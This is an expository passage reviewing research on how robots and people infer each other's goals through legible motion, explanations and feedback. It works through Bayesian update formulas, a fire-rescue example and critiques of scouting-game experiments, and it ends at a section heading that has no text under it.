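Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found that exaggerating a robot's movement beyond a certain point confused people and made them less confident about what the robot intended. They therefore capped how far the path may depart from the expected one. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, later tested legible motion in a physical task that people and a robot did together, and reported better performance and smoother collaboration.

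Legible motion changes the robot's path but not its goal. If the officer can tell early on that the robot is heading for the corridor, she has more time to stop it, but the method gives the robot no way to learn from being stopped. Researchers have since used similar signals in robots that do learn. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) surveys systems in which a robot learns from a person and communicates what it has learned back to that person. People teach one of these robots by guiding its arm, which has inflatable pads wrapped around its joints. When the robot is unsure how to move a joint, the pad there inflates under the teacher's hand.

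### The argument for communicating in both directions

The case that Yuan and colleagues make for two-way communication depends on three premises:

1. If a robot has the wrong goal, explaining that goal will not correct it.
2. If a robot learns without explaining itself, the person cannot see what it has learned.
3. People who can see what a robot has learned give it better feedback.

The conclusion is that a robot working on someone's behalf should both explain itself and learn from the replies.

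The first premise is almost obviously true, as the officer's experience with the corridor showed. The best objection is that the robot's goal may already be right, in which case any change it makes in response to careless or mistaken feedback will be for the worse. In the Fetch example, the person and the robot want the same thing, but the person is mistaken about how the robot works. If the robot learned from her objections that tucking was a waste of time, it might fall over. The players in the rescue experiment also wanted the same thing as their robot, a good route, and disagreed with it only about the map, so they needed only an explanation.

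A robot that tries to defer to people about their priorities, but not about its own joints, can't always tell which of the two a person is objecting to. Suppose the robot inspects the ceiling and finds it mostly sound, so that expected damage in the corridor falls from 6 to 2. With a safety weight of 0.7, the corridor now scores 2 and the yard still scores 3.1, where lower is better. The officer would choose the corridor if she knew this, but she doesn't, so she rejects it. If the robot assumed she had the same information, it would wrongly conclude that her safety weight was above 0.86, since only then would anyone choose the yard, although she answered honestly. If it had first told her about the ceiling, she would have accepted the corridor. This seems to be a better argument for combining explanation with learning than the first premise alone, because it applies even when the robot's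 goal was right to begin with.

Another objection to the first premise is that an explanation can lead to a correction by other means. Once the officer knows that the robot gives safety a weight of only 0.3, she can order it out of the corridor or ask an engineer to change the weight. That may be enough for a robot that makes a few large decisions a day, but it is less practical for one that chooses a new route every minute, because she would have to overrule it again and again.

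The second premise is too strong, because people can learn a good deal by watching. Habibian and colleagues describe many robots that reveal what they have learned as a side effect of how they learn it. A robot arm learning to build a chair might show its teacher two possible movements and ask which she prefers. If the arm picks up the chair leg in both and then carries it to different places, she can infer that it has learned how to grasp the leg but not where to put it. People trying out a powered exoskeleton can feel it adapting to their preferred way of walking.

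In the scouting game, however, watching was not enough. Yuan and colleagues showed some players only the scouts' proposed routes and gave others explanations as well. All the scouts learned in the same way. After about 15 rounds, players who got explanations had become better at estimating the scouts' current priorities, while players who saw only proposals had not improved. A set of four weights is probably harder to read from behaviour than a change in one's own gait. It is therefore safer to assume only that watching a robot reveals part of what it has learned, and that how much it reveals depends on the task.

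The same experiment partly supports the third premise. The rank correlation between the scouts' ranking of the four goals and the player's true ranking was about 0.2 with no explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones. Since the scouts always learned in the same way, the improvement must have come from the players' feedback. But the difference between brief and full explanations was not significant, even though players who got full ones understood the scouts better. These players didn't, or couldn't, use their extra knowledge in their replies. Yuan and colleagues suggest that they may have run out of attention, or that the game gave them little opportunity to use the extra information. With three proposals to accept or reject, players had only eight possible replies in each round.

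Full explanations also took much longer. Players without explanations took 20.8 minutes on average, those with brief ones 22.5, and those with full ones 32.3, for roughly the same number of rounds. In this game, brief explanations produced most of the improvement in feedback in less than 2 extra minutes, and full ones added almost 10 more for no clear gain. An officer with people trapped inside a building would be right to refuse a full explanation. The three premises don't account for the time communication takes, so they don't establish that a robot should communicate both ways whenever it can.

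Habibian and colleagues are more favourable in their survey. They conclude that when robots communicate what they have learned, people can teach them better and trust them more, and people and robots can adapt to each other. They describe an experiment by Mullen and colleagues in which an augmented-reality display showed people what a robot arm had learned, and a wristband vibrated when the arm was unsure what to do next. Teams performed better with both devices than with either alone. Habibian and colleagues also ran their own study, in which people taught a robot arm by moving it, and report that feedback about the arm's learning improved the interaction for both sides.

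However, some of the work in the survey found that denser feedback can make people more aware of what is going on while adding to their mental effort, and that badly designed combinations of signals can confuse them and lower their trust. Many of the studies also measure understanding with questionnaires. Agreeing with the statement "I could tell what the robot had learned" shows that someone feels informed, not that they can predict what the robot will do. Because the survey is about robots that learn, its evidence can help answer whether a learning robot should explain itself, but not whether a robot that already explains itself well would gain much by learning.

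### A comparison of four machines

An experiment to settle this would need four robots that differ only in whether they explain and whether they learn. As before, the officer's safety weight would be 0.7, and each robot would start with 0.3.

| | Does not explain | Explains |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not learn** | Keeps proposing fast, risky routes, and she has to guess why | Keeps proposing them, but she knows why and can expect to overrule it |
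| **Learns** | Shifts towards safer routes, but she can't tell how far its weight has moved | Shifts towards safer routes, and she can see what is still wrong |

Let $Y$ be the average score of the rescues, as judged by the officer's own weights. The important quantity is how much better the robot with both abilities does than one would expect from adding up their separate benefits:

$$Y_{\text{both}} - Y_{\text{explains}} - Y_{\text{learns}} + Y_{\text{neither}}$$

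Suppose the robot with neither ability scores 50, the one that only explains scores 55, and the one that only learns scores 65. Explaining adds 5 points and learning adds 15, so a robot with both should score 70 if neither ability affects the other. A score of 80 would mean each ability made the other more useful, as the third premise predicts. A score of 70 would still be a reason to build both into a robot, but it would not support the idea that explanation improves feedback. A score of 60 would mean the abilities interfered with each other, perhaps because the officer was reading explanations when she should have been replying to proposals.

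The experiments above cover parts of this table. Yuan and colleagues compared robots that learn with robots that learn and explain. In the threat search, Bhat, Shi and colleagues varied whether the robot learned and adopted the person's weights, but did not vary explanation. Dragan and Srinivasa held the robot's goal fixed and varied how clearly its movement revealed that goal. In Chakraborti and colleagues' main study, all the players could ask for explanations, but the robot didn't learn from the players. We can't fill in the formula by taking one number from each experiment, because their tasks and scores aren't comparable.

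A fair test would give the officer the same power to reject a route with all four robots. Otherwise, the learning robots might do better only because she could stop them. For the two that don't learn, a rejection would cancel that route and leave the weights unchanged. All four should also have the same total time, so that reading an explanation leaves her less time for the rescue. Besides the score, the researchers would need to record how wrong the robot was about her priorities and how wrong she was about the robot's, or they could not tell whether mutual understanding had produced the result.

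The choice of starting weights matters most. If the robots begin at 0.7, there is nothing to learn, and a robot that only explains should do at least as well as one that explains and learns. If they begin at 0.3, the learning robots have an advantage. Yuan and colleagues' scouts always had something to learn, because they started every game with equal weights on all four goals, which matched none of the seven missions. A robot that brings sensible priorities from its last fifty rescues may have nothing to learn. Half of the officers should therefore get a robot that starts with the right weights, without being told so, because in practice they would have to find that out.

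## How a robot infers a person's values from feedback

A robot that learns someone's values in the middle of a task has little evidence. If a fire officer approves one route and rejects another, the robot has to infer from those replies how much weight she gives each goal. To do this, it needs some model of how she decides, because a "yes" from an officer who has compared both routes reveals more about her priorities than a "yes" from one who trusts the robot and hasn't looked at them.

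### From a reply to a set of weights

The scouts designed by Yuan and colleagues start every game with a weight of 0.25 on each of their four goals (time, devices, exploration and resources). They forecast how well each possible plan would do on each goal. Since most of the map is hidden at first, they try each plan on several possible maps and average the results. A plan's score is the sum of its four average results, each multiplied by that goal's weight.

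The scouts then propose the highest-scoring plan, with one move per scout. Yuan and colleagues chose this over having the scouts propose whatever would teach them the most, because the most informative proposal is usually the one the scouts are least sure about, and such proposals make robots look unreliable. The highest-scoring plan also shows the commander the scouts' current estimate of what she wants. If all three propose to walk past suspicious devices, a commander who cares about the devices can see what is wrong with that estimate.

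To learn from the reply, the scouts work out how likely the commander would be to accept each proposal if their current weights $w$ were correct. They compare the results of plans that include the proposal with the results of plans that leave it out:

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{e^{\beta_1\, w \cdot f_{\text{with}}}}{e^{\beta_1\, w \cdot f_{\text{with}}} + e^{\beta_1\, w \cdot f_{\text{without}}}}$$

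$\beta_1$ measures how closely the scouts expect the commander to follow her weights. If it is 0, they expect her to accept or reject each proposal with equal probability, and if it is very high, they expect her to accept every proposal her weights favour.

The scouts then adjust their weights in the direction that makes her actual reply more probable:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta\, g(m), \qquad g(m) = \beta_1 \sum_{i=1}^{3} (m_i - p_i)\, d_i$$

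Here $m_i$ is 1 if she accepted scout $i$'s proposal and 0 if she rejected it, $p_i$ is the probability of acceptance from the first formula, and $d_i$ is $f_{\text{with}} - f_{\text{without}}$ for that proposal. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. The scouts then correct the weights so they are positive and add up to 1 again.

For example, a proposal might gain 4 points on devices, 1 on exploration and 1 on resources, but lose 2 on time. With four equal weights, the overall gain is 1, and with $\beta_1 = 1$ the scouts expect her to accept with a probability of 73%. At a learning rate of 0.1, if she accepts, the weight on devices rises from 0.25 to 0.33 and the weight on time falls to 0.17. If she rejects the proposal, the weight on devices falls to 0.03 and the weight on time rises to 0.47. The rejection changes the estimate almost three times as much because the scouts expected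 her to accept.

The scouts store only this one set of weights, with no measure of its uncertainty. This is enough to choose a plan because the score is a weighted sum. But unless the learning rate falls during the game, a careless reply in the fifteenth round can distort the weights as much as one in the first.

### Why this reply and not another

So far the scouts take each reply at face value. Yuan and colleagues add a second level, at which the scouts also consider why the commander gave this combination of replies rather than one of the seven others. They compare this to hearing someone say she likes warm coffee. "Warm" is close in meaning to "hot", but a listener will conclude she doesn't want it hot, because otherwise she would have said "hot".

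For each of the eight possible replies, the scouts work out what their weights would become if they took it at face value. They assume that the commander can foresee this, and that she tends to choose replies that bring them closer to her true weights $w^*$:

$$P(\text{reply } m) = \frac{e^{-\beta_2 \lVert w_m - w^* \rVert^2}}{\sum_{m'} e^{-\beta_2 \lVert w_{m'} - w^* \rVert^2}}, \qquad w_m = w + \eta\, g(m)$$

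The double bars stand for the distance between two sets of weights, and $\beta_2$ is how consistently she picks the most helpful reply. The full update has one more term than before:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta\, g(m) + 2\beta_2 \eta^2 \big( g(m) - \mathbb{E}[g] \big)$$

$\mathbb{E}[g]$ is the average step over all eight replies, weighted by their probabilities. The extra term therefore pushes the estimate further towards whatever distinguishes her reply from the alternatives. In the example above, with $\beta_2 = 10$, an acceptance raises the weight on devices to about 0.39 rather than 0.33.

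The formula requires the commander's true weights, which the scouts don't know, so they use their own first-level estimate instead. The drawback is that any reply they receive will look like the most helpful one she could have given. The second level can therefore make them learn more from a reply, but never lead them to conclude that it was unhelpful.

The method comes from *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a paper on machines that learn from examples a teacher picks. An ordinary learner uses only the example it receives, while the paper's learner also compares it with the examples the teacher passed over. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, this learner makes at least as much progress at each step as an ordinary one. The main condition is that the chosen example moves the learner closer to the right answer than the teacher's second choice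 would have.

The researchers also tested the learner with human teachers. Participants taught it which squares of a 5-by-5 map were good, bad or neutral by choosing the most helpful of ten arrows at each step. On every map, the learner that expected teaching improved significantly more than an ordinary learner. It did worse with people than with a machine teacher, as expected, because the researchers had designed it around the machine's way of teaching.

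However, the researchers had asked participants to be helpful and had shown them what the learner currently believed. The result shows that people can teach this way, but they may not do so unprompted. The comparison of explanations in the scouting game doesn't settle the question, because every group played with scouts that used both levels.

### When a person follows advice out of trust

A person may follow a robot's advice because she agrees with it or because she trusts the robot. Bhat and colleagues allow for both in the threat search:

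$$P(\text{accept}) = t + (1-t)\,p \qquad\qquad P(\text{override}) = (1-t)(1-p)$$

Trust, $t$, runs from 0 to 1 and is the probability that she follows the advice without weighing it up. Otherwise she decides for herself, and $p$ is the probability that she then happens to choose what the robot recommended. It depends on the expected loss $L$ from each option, according to her own weights:

$$p = \frac{e^{-\kappa L_{\text{advised}}}}{e^{-\kappa L_{\text{advised}}} + e^{-\kappa L_{\text{other}}}}$$

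The rationality coefficient $\kappa$ works like $\beta_1$ in the scouting game. The higher $\kappa$ is, the more reliably the person picks the option with the smaller loss.

Suppose there is a 70% chance of a threat at the next site. As before, meeting a threat without protection reduces health by 10 units, and deploying the armoured robot takes 10 units of time. The rationality coefficient is 1 and trust is 0.6. The person's safety weight (the weight on health) is either 0.7 or 0.3. The robot considers both equally likely and advises her to go in without protection.

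| | Safety weight 0.7 | Safety weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without protection | 0.7 × 0.7 × 10 = 4.9 | 0.3 × 0.7 × 10 = 2.1 |
| Expected loss with protection | 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 | 0.7 × 10 = 7.0 |
| Chance of going unprotected if she decides for herself ($p$) | 13.0% | 99.3% |
| Chance of accepting the advice | 65.2% | 99.7% |
| Chance of overriding it | 34.8% | 0.3% |

The robot updates its belief with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each safety weight by the probability of her response given that weight, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If she overrides the advice, the probability that her safety weight is 0.7 becomes 0.348 / (0.348 + 0.003), or about 0.99. If she accepts, it becomes 0.652 / (0.652 + 0.997), or about 0.40.

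An override is strong evidence because someone with a safety weight of 0.3 would almost never override this advice. An acceptance is weak evidence because both kinds of person usually accept, one because she agrees and the other mostly because she trusts the robot. The higher her trust, the less an acceptance reveals:

| Trust | Probability of a 0.7 safety weight after an acceptance | After an override | How often someone with a 0.7 safety weight overrides |
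|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 87% |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 61% |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.50 | Never happens | 0% |

Trust doesn't change what a robot can infer from an override, because $(1-t)$ is the same for both kinds of person and cancels out, but trust does make overrides rarer. A robot with the wrong values therefore learns most slowly from the people who trust it most. This is a reason for a robot to ask trusting people directly about their priorities rather than rely on approval alone.

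The robot also has to know how much she trusts it. Bhat and colleagues asked participants to report their trust after every site, but outside an experiment a robot would usually have to guess. If it assumed her trust was 0.3 when it was actually 0.9, an acceptance would lower the probability of the higher safety weight to 0.28, when that probability should fall only to 0.48.

Bhat and colleagues' robot considers the whole range of possible weights, not just two, and takes the average as its estimate. In the two-weight version, that average starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.70 after an override or falls to 0.46 after an acceptance. Protection is the better choice at this site for anyone with a safety weight above 0.59. If the robot used its estimate as its own weight when giving advice, one override would change its advice.

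The result also depends on the prior, which is what the robot assumes about a person's values before observing her. If the robot had started out 90% sure that her safety weight was 0.7, an acceptance would have lowered its confidence only to 85%. In one experiment, Bhat, Shi and colleagues used a uniform prior, which treats every weight as equally likely. In another, they used an informed prior, built by running the same inference on data from an earlier study and averaging the results.

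### Teaching on purpose

In Bhat and colleagues' model, the person chooses what is best for her at the current site, without considering what the robot will learn from her choice. But in the cooperative game, she has a reason to teach the robot her values. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac and colleagues call a person who teaches in this way "pedagogic", and a robot that takes her teaching into account when interpreting her actions "pragmatic".

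In one example, a person wants to make soup, but the robot believes she wants salad. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread, but only the salad needs spinach. On her second turn, she waits instead of adding spinach. An ordinary robot assumes that she acts as if the robot already knew her goal, and it fails to work out that she wants soup. A pragmatic robot reasons that she would have added the spinach if she had wanted salad, and it switches to soup. Her actions are the same in both cases, so the different outcomes come only from how the robot interprets them.

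The probability that she chooses action $a_H$ is

$$P(a_H) \propto e^{\beta\, Q(s,\, b_R,\, a_H,\, a_R;\, \theta)}$$

where $s$ is the state of the kitchen, $b_R$ is the robot's belief about which dish she wants, $a_R$ is the robot's action, and $\theta$ is her actual goal. $Q$ is the best total reward the two can expect from there, and $\beta$ is again her rationality. Since $Q$ includes everything that follows, an action that corrects the robot's belief can score higher than one that is more useful right now.

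The robot updates its belief with Bayes' rule, using this formula as the likelihood of each of the person's actions. But the problem is circular, because $Q$ depends on how the robot will interpret her, and the robot's interpretation depends on $Q$. Fisac and colleagues look for a pair of strategies that fit each other, starting at the last step of the task and working backwards.

They calculated how often the pair would make the right dish when there were four recipes:

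| Rationality of the person ($\beta$) | Ordinary person and robot | Pedagogic person and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

The improvement is large, but no people took part. The comparison also changes both partners at once, so it doesn't show how well a pragmatic robot would do with someone who isn't teaching.

The person's and the robot's strategies may fit together in more than one way. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person with a red and a blue button. Pressing the red one could mean "pick up the red object", but "pick up the blue object" would work just as well if she and the robot both expected it. If they expect different conventions, she will press the button she thinks is correct and get the wrong object every time. People usually settle on the obvious convention, but both conventions satisfy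 the formulas equally well.

### When the person can't see what the robot believes

Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that a person can't observe the robot's belief directly. But they assume she can work it out from the robot's behaviour, and they treat any errors as noise in her choices. Li and colleagues try to model how she works it out.

They do this with a particle filter, a method that tracks something hidden by keeping many guesses about it and discarding those that fit badly. For example, the officer might start with 100 guesses about the robot's safety weight, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The robot heads for the corridor. A robot with a weight above about 0.55 would have taken the yard, so she drops the guesses above that point and copies the rest until she has 100 again. When she rejects the corridor, she shifts all her guesses upwards, because she expects the rejection to raise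 the robot's estimate. After several rounds, the guesses should cluster around the robot's actual estimate. In Li and colleagues' version, each guess is a full set of probabilities rather than a single number.

Li and colleagues' method drops the assumption that the person can see what the robot believes, but only on the person's side. The robot doesn't know what she thinks it believes, so it uses its actual belief in its own calculations and, in effect, still interprets her actions as if she could see that belief. Li and colleagues argue that this does no harm in the end because her estimate and the robot's belief become the same once the method has converged, but much of the learning has to happen before then.

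Experiments compared the method with three others in a kitchen task and on a grid where the two partners collect rewards. In the kitchen, the robot using this method became the most confident in the person's true goal, and the pair earned the highest average reward in the two most complex versions, which had eight and ten recipes. On the grid, its estimate of the person's values was the most accurate.

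No real people took part in these experiments either. The researchers simulated the person with a formula much like Fisac and colleagues' and averaged the results over ten runs. The new method assumes that people choose according to this formula, which gave it an advantage over one rival method that assumes people are perfectly rational. The simulated person also took the robot's actions into account only when the method was designed for a person who does so, so part of the improvement may come from a more cooperative simulated partner.

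A further test varied how rational the simulated person was. At a rationality of 0.5, she behaved so randomly that her estimate of the robot's belief never settled. Her estimate took about 260 steps to match the robot's actual belief at 1, about 140 at 5, and about 80 at 10. But the robot learned her true goal less well at 10 than at 5. Li and colleagues suggest that highly rational people are worse at choosing actions that teach the robot. In Fisac and colleagues' calculations, by contrast, success rose with rationality until it reached 100%. The drop may therefore come from Li and colleagues' method, or from chance variation among the ten runs.

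Even 80 steps is a lot to ask of a person directing a rescue, and she couldn't keep track of 100 guesses in her head. It would be simpler for the robot to tell her its current estimate, as the scouts do for players who get full explanations.

### Careless replies

All these methods use a rationality coefficient, a number for how consistently a person acts on their values, and they misjudge those values if it is set too high. Suppose the person in the threat search has a safety weight of 0.3, but she is tired, so her coefficient is 0.1 rather than the 1 that the robot assumes. She now overrides the advice to go unprotected about 15% of the time, while the robot expects someone with her values to do so 0.3% of the time. After one such override, the robot is 99% sure that her safety weight is 0.7. With the correct coefficient, it would be only 59% sure.

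The error can then reinforce itself. A robot that adopts its new estimate will start advising her to use protection, which she doesn't want. If she accepts the advice because she trusts the robot, it will treat her acceptance as further evidence that she cares about safety. Two overrides in a row would change its advice back, but with a trust of 0.6 she would override it only about a quarter of the time, and with 0.9 only about 6%.

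One remedy is to estimate each person's rationality along with her weights, but this takes more data, and the two can be hard to tell apart. Someone who accepts the same kind of route half the time may be careless, or she may be attentive and find the options about equally good. A robot could help distinguish these cases by occasionally proposing a route that is worse on every goal, which an attentive person should always reject.

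### People who aren't teaching

A robot that expects to be taught will mistake ordinary actions for teaching. In Fisac and colleagues' kitchen example, if the cook waited because her phone rang, the pragmatic robot would still take this as a sign that she wanted soup.

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues tested the extreme case of a teacher who picked examples at random. The learner then gained nothing by expecting a helpful teacher. The researchers attribute this to over-interpretation, since the learner looked for reasons behind choices that had none. The scouts run the same risk, because their second level treats every reply as the best one available. In the earlier example, an absent-minded rejection would cut the weight on devices from 0.25 to 0.03 at the first level, and the second level would reduce it to zero.

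A learner can benefit even from an unhelpful teacher if it knows how the teacher chooses examples. In another experiment, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues used a teacher that always chose the least helpful example. A learner that expected this still learned effectively, while an ordinary one barely improved. A robot therefore needs the right model of the person. If it has just met someone, it would do better to take her replies at face value at first, and look for further meaning in them only once she has shown signs of teaching.

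### A wrong picture of the robot

An attentive, consistent person who is keen to teach a robot can still mislead it if she is wrong about what it can do. Suppose the officer cares more about safety than speed but believes that the robot can't cross the wet yard, so she approves the corridor as the only way through. The robot can cross the yard, and it infers from her approval that her safety weight is below 0.55.

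*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) argues that most work on value alignment overlooks this problem. In its example, a user asks a household robot for tea. The robot would use the nearest leaves, the poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard. She also gives it a plan: fetch the ladder, climb it, take down the good leaves and make the tea. The robot can't climb ladders, which she doesn't know, but her plan still shows that she doesn't want just any tea.

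A person's stated goal, $G^H$, is misaligned with her true goal, $G^*$, if the robot can achieve $G^H$ without achieving $G^*$. For example, if she asks for tea, the robot could make it with poor leaves. Asking her whether tea is all she wants won't help much, because people leave out what they take for granted. She would never think to tell the robot to make the tea with water.

Their robot therefore simulates her plan as she imagines it, with a robot that can climb. Whatever is true at the end of this simulation includes everything she wants, along with some side effects she may not care about, such as the ladder standing by the cupboard. If the robot can bring about all of it in some other way, it does so without asking anything. If it can't, it asks about one item at a time. It considers an item more likely to be part of her goal if wanting that item would explain why she chose such a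 long plan:

$$P(\text{item } f \text{ is part of her goal}) \propto e^{-\beta\, \lvert C(\text{her plan}) - C(\text{best plan for her stated goal and } f) \rvert}$$

$C$ is the number of steps in a plan. Fetching a ladder makes good sense for someone who wants the leaves on the top shelf, but not for someone who only wants tea. In the tea example, the robot needed about four questions on average.

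Mechergui and Sreedharan also tested the method on 25 standard planning problems. In 13 of them, the robot found a suitable plan without asking any questions, while asking about every item would have taken between 13 and 69 questions. In block-stacking problems, which had few items to ask about, the method saved hardly any questions. Again, no people took part. The researchers created the simulated person's misunderstandings by deleting random facts from the robot's model of the task, and the simulated person answered every question correctly.

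The method also assumes that the robot knows exactly what the person believes about it, including where she is wrong. Mechergui and Sreedharan list relaxing this assumption as future work, but working out what she believes is the hardest part of the problem. If the robot knew she thought it could climb, it could also tell her that it can't, and she could then suggest a plan that works.

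## How a person learns what a robot is aiming at

A robot that learns what a person wants also has to show her what it has concluded, and the two aims can conflict. Suppose the warehouse robot has narrowed the fire officer's safety weight to between 0.5 and 0.9, with every value in that range equally likely, and has time to ask her about one of two choices ahead. At the loading bay, anyone with a weight above about 0.55 would want the yard rather than the corridor. Further on there are two staircases, and anyone with a weight above 0.7 would want the safer one. If the robot proposes the yard, a consistent officer has about an 88% chance of accepting, and the robot will probably learn little. If it proposes the safer staircase, she is as likely to refuse as to accept, and either answer halves the range. The staircase question should yield 1 bit of information, the same as the result of a fair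 coin toss, and the yard question about 0.54 bits.

But an officer who faced only close calls would reject half the robot's proposals. The scouts designed by Yuan and colleagues avoid this by always proposing their current best plan. This choice is sensible but untested, because every player in the experiment had scouts that chose proposals this way. We don't know how much more the scouts could have learned by proposing close calls, or whether players would then have thought them unreliable.

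Even the best plan reveals less about a robot's goals when the observer doesn't know the alternatives. When the robot heads for the yard, the officer knows that the corridor was the alternative, so she can conclude that the robot's safety weight is above 0.55. But a player who sees a scout heading west across a mostly hidden map doesn't know which other paths the scouts considered, or how each would have done on the four goals. The path could mean that the scouts are in a hurry or that they expect to find a device there.

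### How the scouts explain their proposals

The scouts' explanations use templates with gaps for content that the planner supplies. This content includes what the scouts have seen, their current estimate of the player's weights and the state of the game.

A brief explanation is one sentence about a proposal's main benefit, for example that a scout's path is in the top 1% of the paths considered for saving time. A full explanation adds the drawbacks, for example that the scout "wants to save more time at the cost of map exploration and resource collection", and describes how the scouts' weights are changing. These additions matter because a brief explanation leaves out the weights behind the path. A path may be among the fastest because the scouts give speed a high weight, or because the quickest way happens to pass a suspicious device. The player can tell which more easily by knowing what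 the scouts would give up to save time.

The program can also shorten a kind of explanation that a player has already read several times, an idea that Yuan and colleagues took from research on apes. Many chimpanzees raise an arm when they are about to hit another chimpanzee in play, and over repeated encounters the raised arm becomes a signal that starts the game.

After every reply, players rate how satisfied they are with the latest proposal and explanation. The program uses these ratings to choose its next template through a hidden Markov model, which tracks the kind of explanation the player finds useful, since this changes over time and can't be observed directly.

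In a simplified example, a player wants to hear either about benefits only or about costs as well, and the program assigns each preference a probability of 50%. It sends a sentence about benefits only, and she gives it a low rating. If players who want to hear about costs give such sentences a low rating 70% of the time, and other players do so 20% of the time, the probability that she wants to hear about costs rises to 78%. If there is also a 10% chance that her preference changes before the next round, the program lowers this to 72%. It then sends a sentence that includes costs.

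This approach rewards explanations people like, which may not be the ones that teach them most. A player who finds costs tedious will give low ratings to sentences about them, even if those sentences could correct her understanding of the scouts. The experiment didn't compare adjusted explanations with fixed ones, so it doesn't show whether the adjustment helped.

### The scouting game

The game takes place on a board of 20 by 20 tiles. The scouts start in the bottom right corner and have to find a safe path to the top left. A tile stays hidden until a scout comes close enough to see it. Detours to investigate devices or collect resources (gold bricks) can take extra time.

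The player sees her mission as four percentages, one for each goal, but she can't send them to the scouts or steer the scouts herself. Of the seven possible missions, four had one dominant goal, two had two equally important goals, and one gave weight to every goal except resources. If the player accepts a scout's proposal, the scout follows it as far as the terrain allows. If she rejects it, the scout makes a new plan from the revised estimate of her priorities, without asking again in that round. The researchers allowed only one set of proposals per round because a player who could keep refusing until she got the path she wanted would in effect be controlling the scouts directly.

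The players were students at two Californian universities who took part online for course credit. Before starting, they had to pass a test on the rules. The researchers randomly assigned them to get proposals only, brief explanations or full explanations. Every two rounds, they moved four sliders to show what they thought the scouts currently believed about the players' priorities. The scouts never used these answers. Every five rounds, the players answered an attention-check question and questions about their trust in the scouts. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

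| | Proposals only | Brief explanations | Full explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who passed the test on the rules | 56 | 53 | 58 |
| Left after attention checks | 49 | 47 | 52 |
| Left after removal of outliers | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Average number of rounds | 15.4 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Average playing time | 20.8 min | 22.5 min | 32.3 min |
| Time per round | 81 s | 82 s | 120 s |
| Scouts' accuracy about the player's priorities | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
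| Players' accuracy about the scouts' estimate | No improvement | Improved | Improved, and the highest |

Attention checks reduced the number of players from 167 to 148, and removing outliers reduced it to 135. An outlier was a player whose accuracy score, or whose scouts' score, was unusually far from the middle half of the scores at any point in the game. This rule is somewhat suspect because it excludes people based on the results the experiment was meant to measure. It removed seven players from the group with full explanations, four from the group with none and two from the group with brief ones. If the long explanations had confused those seven, the results from the remaining 45 would make full explanations look better than they are.

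### What a correlation of 0.5 means

Kendall's rank correlation compares two rankings one pair of items at a time. Four goals make six pairs. If the two rankings agree on the order of $C$ pairs and disagree on $D$, and neither contains ties, the correlation is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{6}$$

Suppose the priorities in a player's mission are, in order, devices, exploration, time and resources. The scouts think the order is exploration, devices, resources and time. Of the six pairs, they have two in the wrong order (devices and exploration, time and resources) and four in the right order, so the correlation is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33.

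By this formula, an average of 0.2 means the scouts put 60% of the pairs in the right order, while 0.4 means 70% and 0.5 means 75%. Guessing at random would get 50%. Scouts that gave no explanations therefore did only slightly better than chance after about 15 rounds, even though they were learning the whole time.

Ties between goals can lower the highest possible score. Suppose a mission gives time 70% and each of the other three goals 10%. Only the three pairs that include time have a correct order, so scouts that knew time came first could score no more than 0.5 on the simple formula. A common correction for ties would raise this to about 0.71 if the scouts' own estimate contained no ties. Several of the missions had equally important goals, so an average of 0.5 may be closer to the best possible score than it looks.

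Using ranks also discards some of what the sliders recorded. Suppose the scouts' weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A player who answers 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22 gets a perfect rank correlation, although she thinks the scouts value the goals almost equally. Another player who answers 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 scores only 0.67, but her errors add up to 0.2, compared with 0.32 for the first player. Which of them understands the scouts better depends on whether the next decision involves the two least important goals.

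### Who learned what, and when

The scouts' accuracy levelled off after about a quarter of the game, and by then the groups already differed. The statistics Yuan and colleagues report imply that the type of explanation accounted for about 22% of the variation in accuracy at that point and about 15% at the end. So explanations seem to have been most useful in the first few rounds, when the scouts' weights, which started out equal, were furthest from the mission's.

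Players took longer to learn about the scouts. Accuracy levelled off about halfway through the game for players given full explanations and three-quarters of the way through for those given brief ones. From the halfway point on, players with full explanations were significantly more accurate than both other groups. Players with brief explanations were not significantly more accurate than those with none until the end. The type of explanation accounted for about 10% of the variation in players' accuracy halfway through and 14% at the end, so the gap between the groups grew.

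Players who saw only proposals did not improve, although the sliders reminded them every other round to think about the scouts' beliefs. They might have done better with more practice, since they saw only about 15 sets of proposals on a mostly hidden map.

Brief explanations added only about a second per round, so most of that group's extra playing time came from playing an average of one more round.

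### Understanding the scouts or assuming they agree

A player could have become more accurate without learning anything about the scouts. If she assumed that they already knew her mission and always set the sliders to her own four percentages, her accuracy would equal theirs, because both scores compare the same two rankings. Her score would then rise only because the scouts were learning her mission. On average, such players would score 0.2 at the end with no explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones.

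Two of the results suggest that players did more than assume the scouts agreed with them. First, the scouts' accuracy levelled off after a quarter of the game, and players who only assumed agreement would have stopped improving then too. Second, players with full explanations understood the scouts significantly better than those with brief ones, although the scouts' accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups. The extra benefit of full explanations is therefore probably real. The improvement with brief explanations is harder to interpret, because both the scouts and the players in that group did better than with no explanations.

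A stricter test would have the scouts act on wrong weights for part of the game and check whether the players noticed. A player who assumes the scouts agree with them would then score badly. The test would also cover the most dangerous case for the officer, when she wrongly thinks a robot shares her priorities.

### Why better understanding didn't produce better teaching

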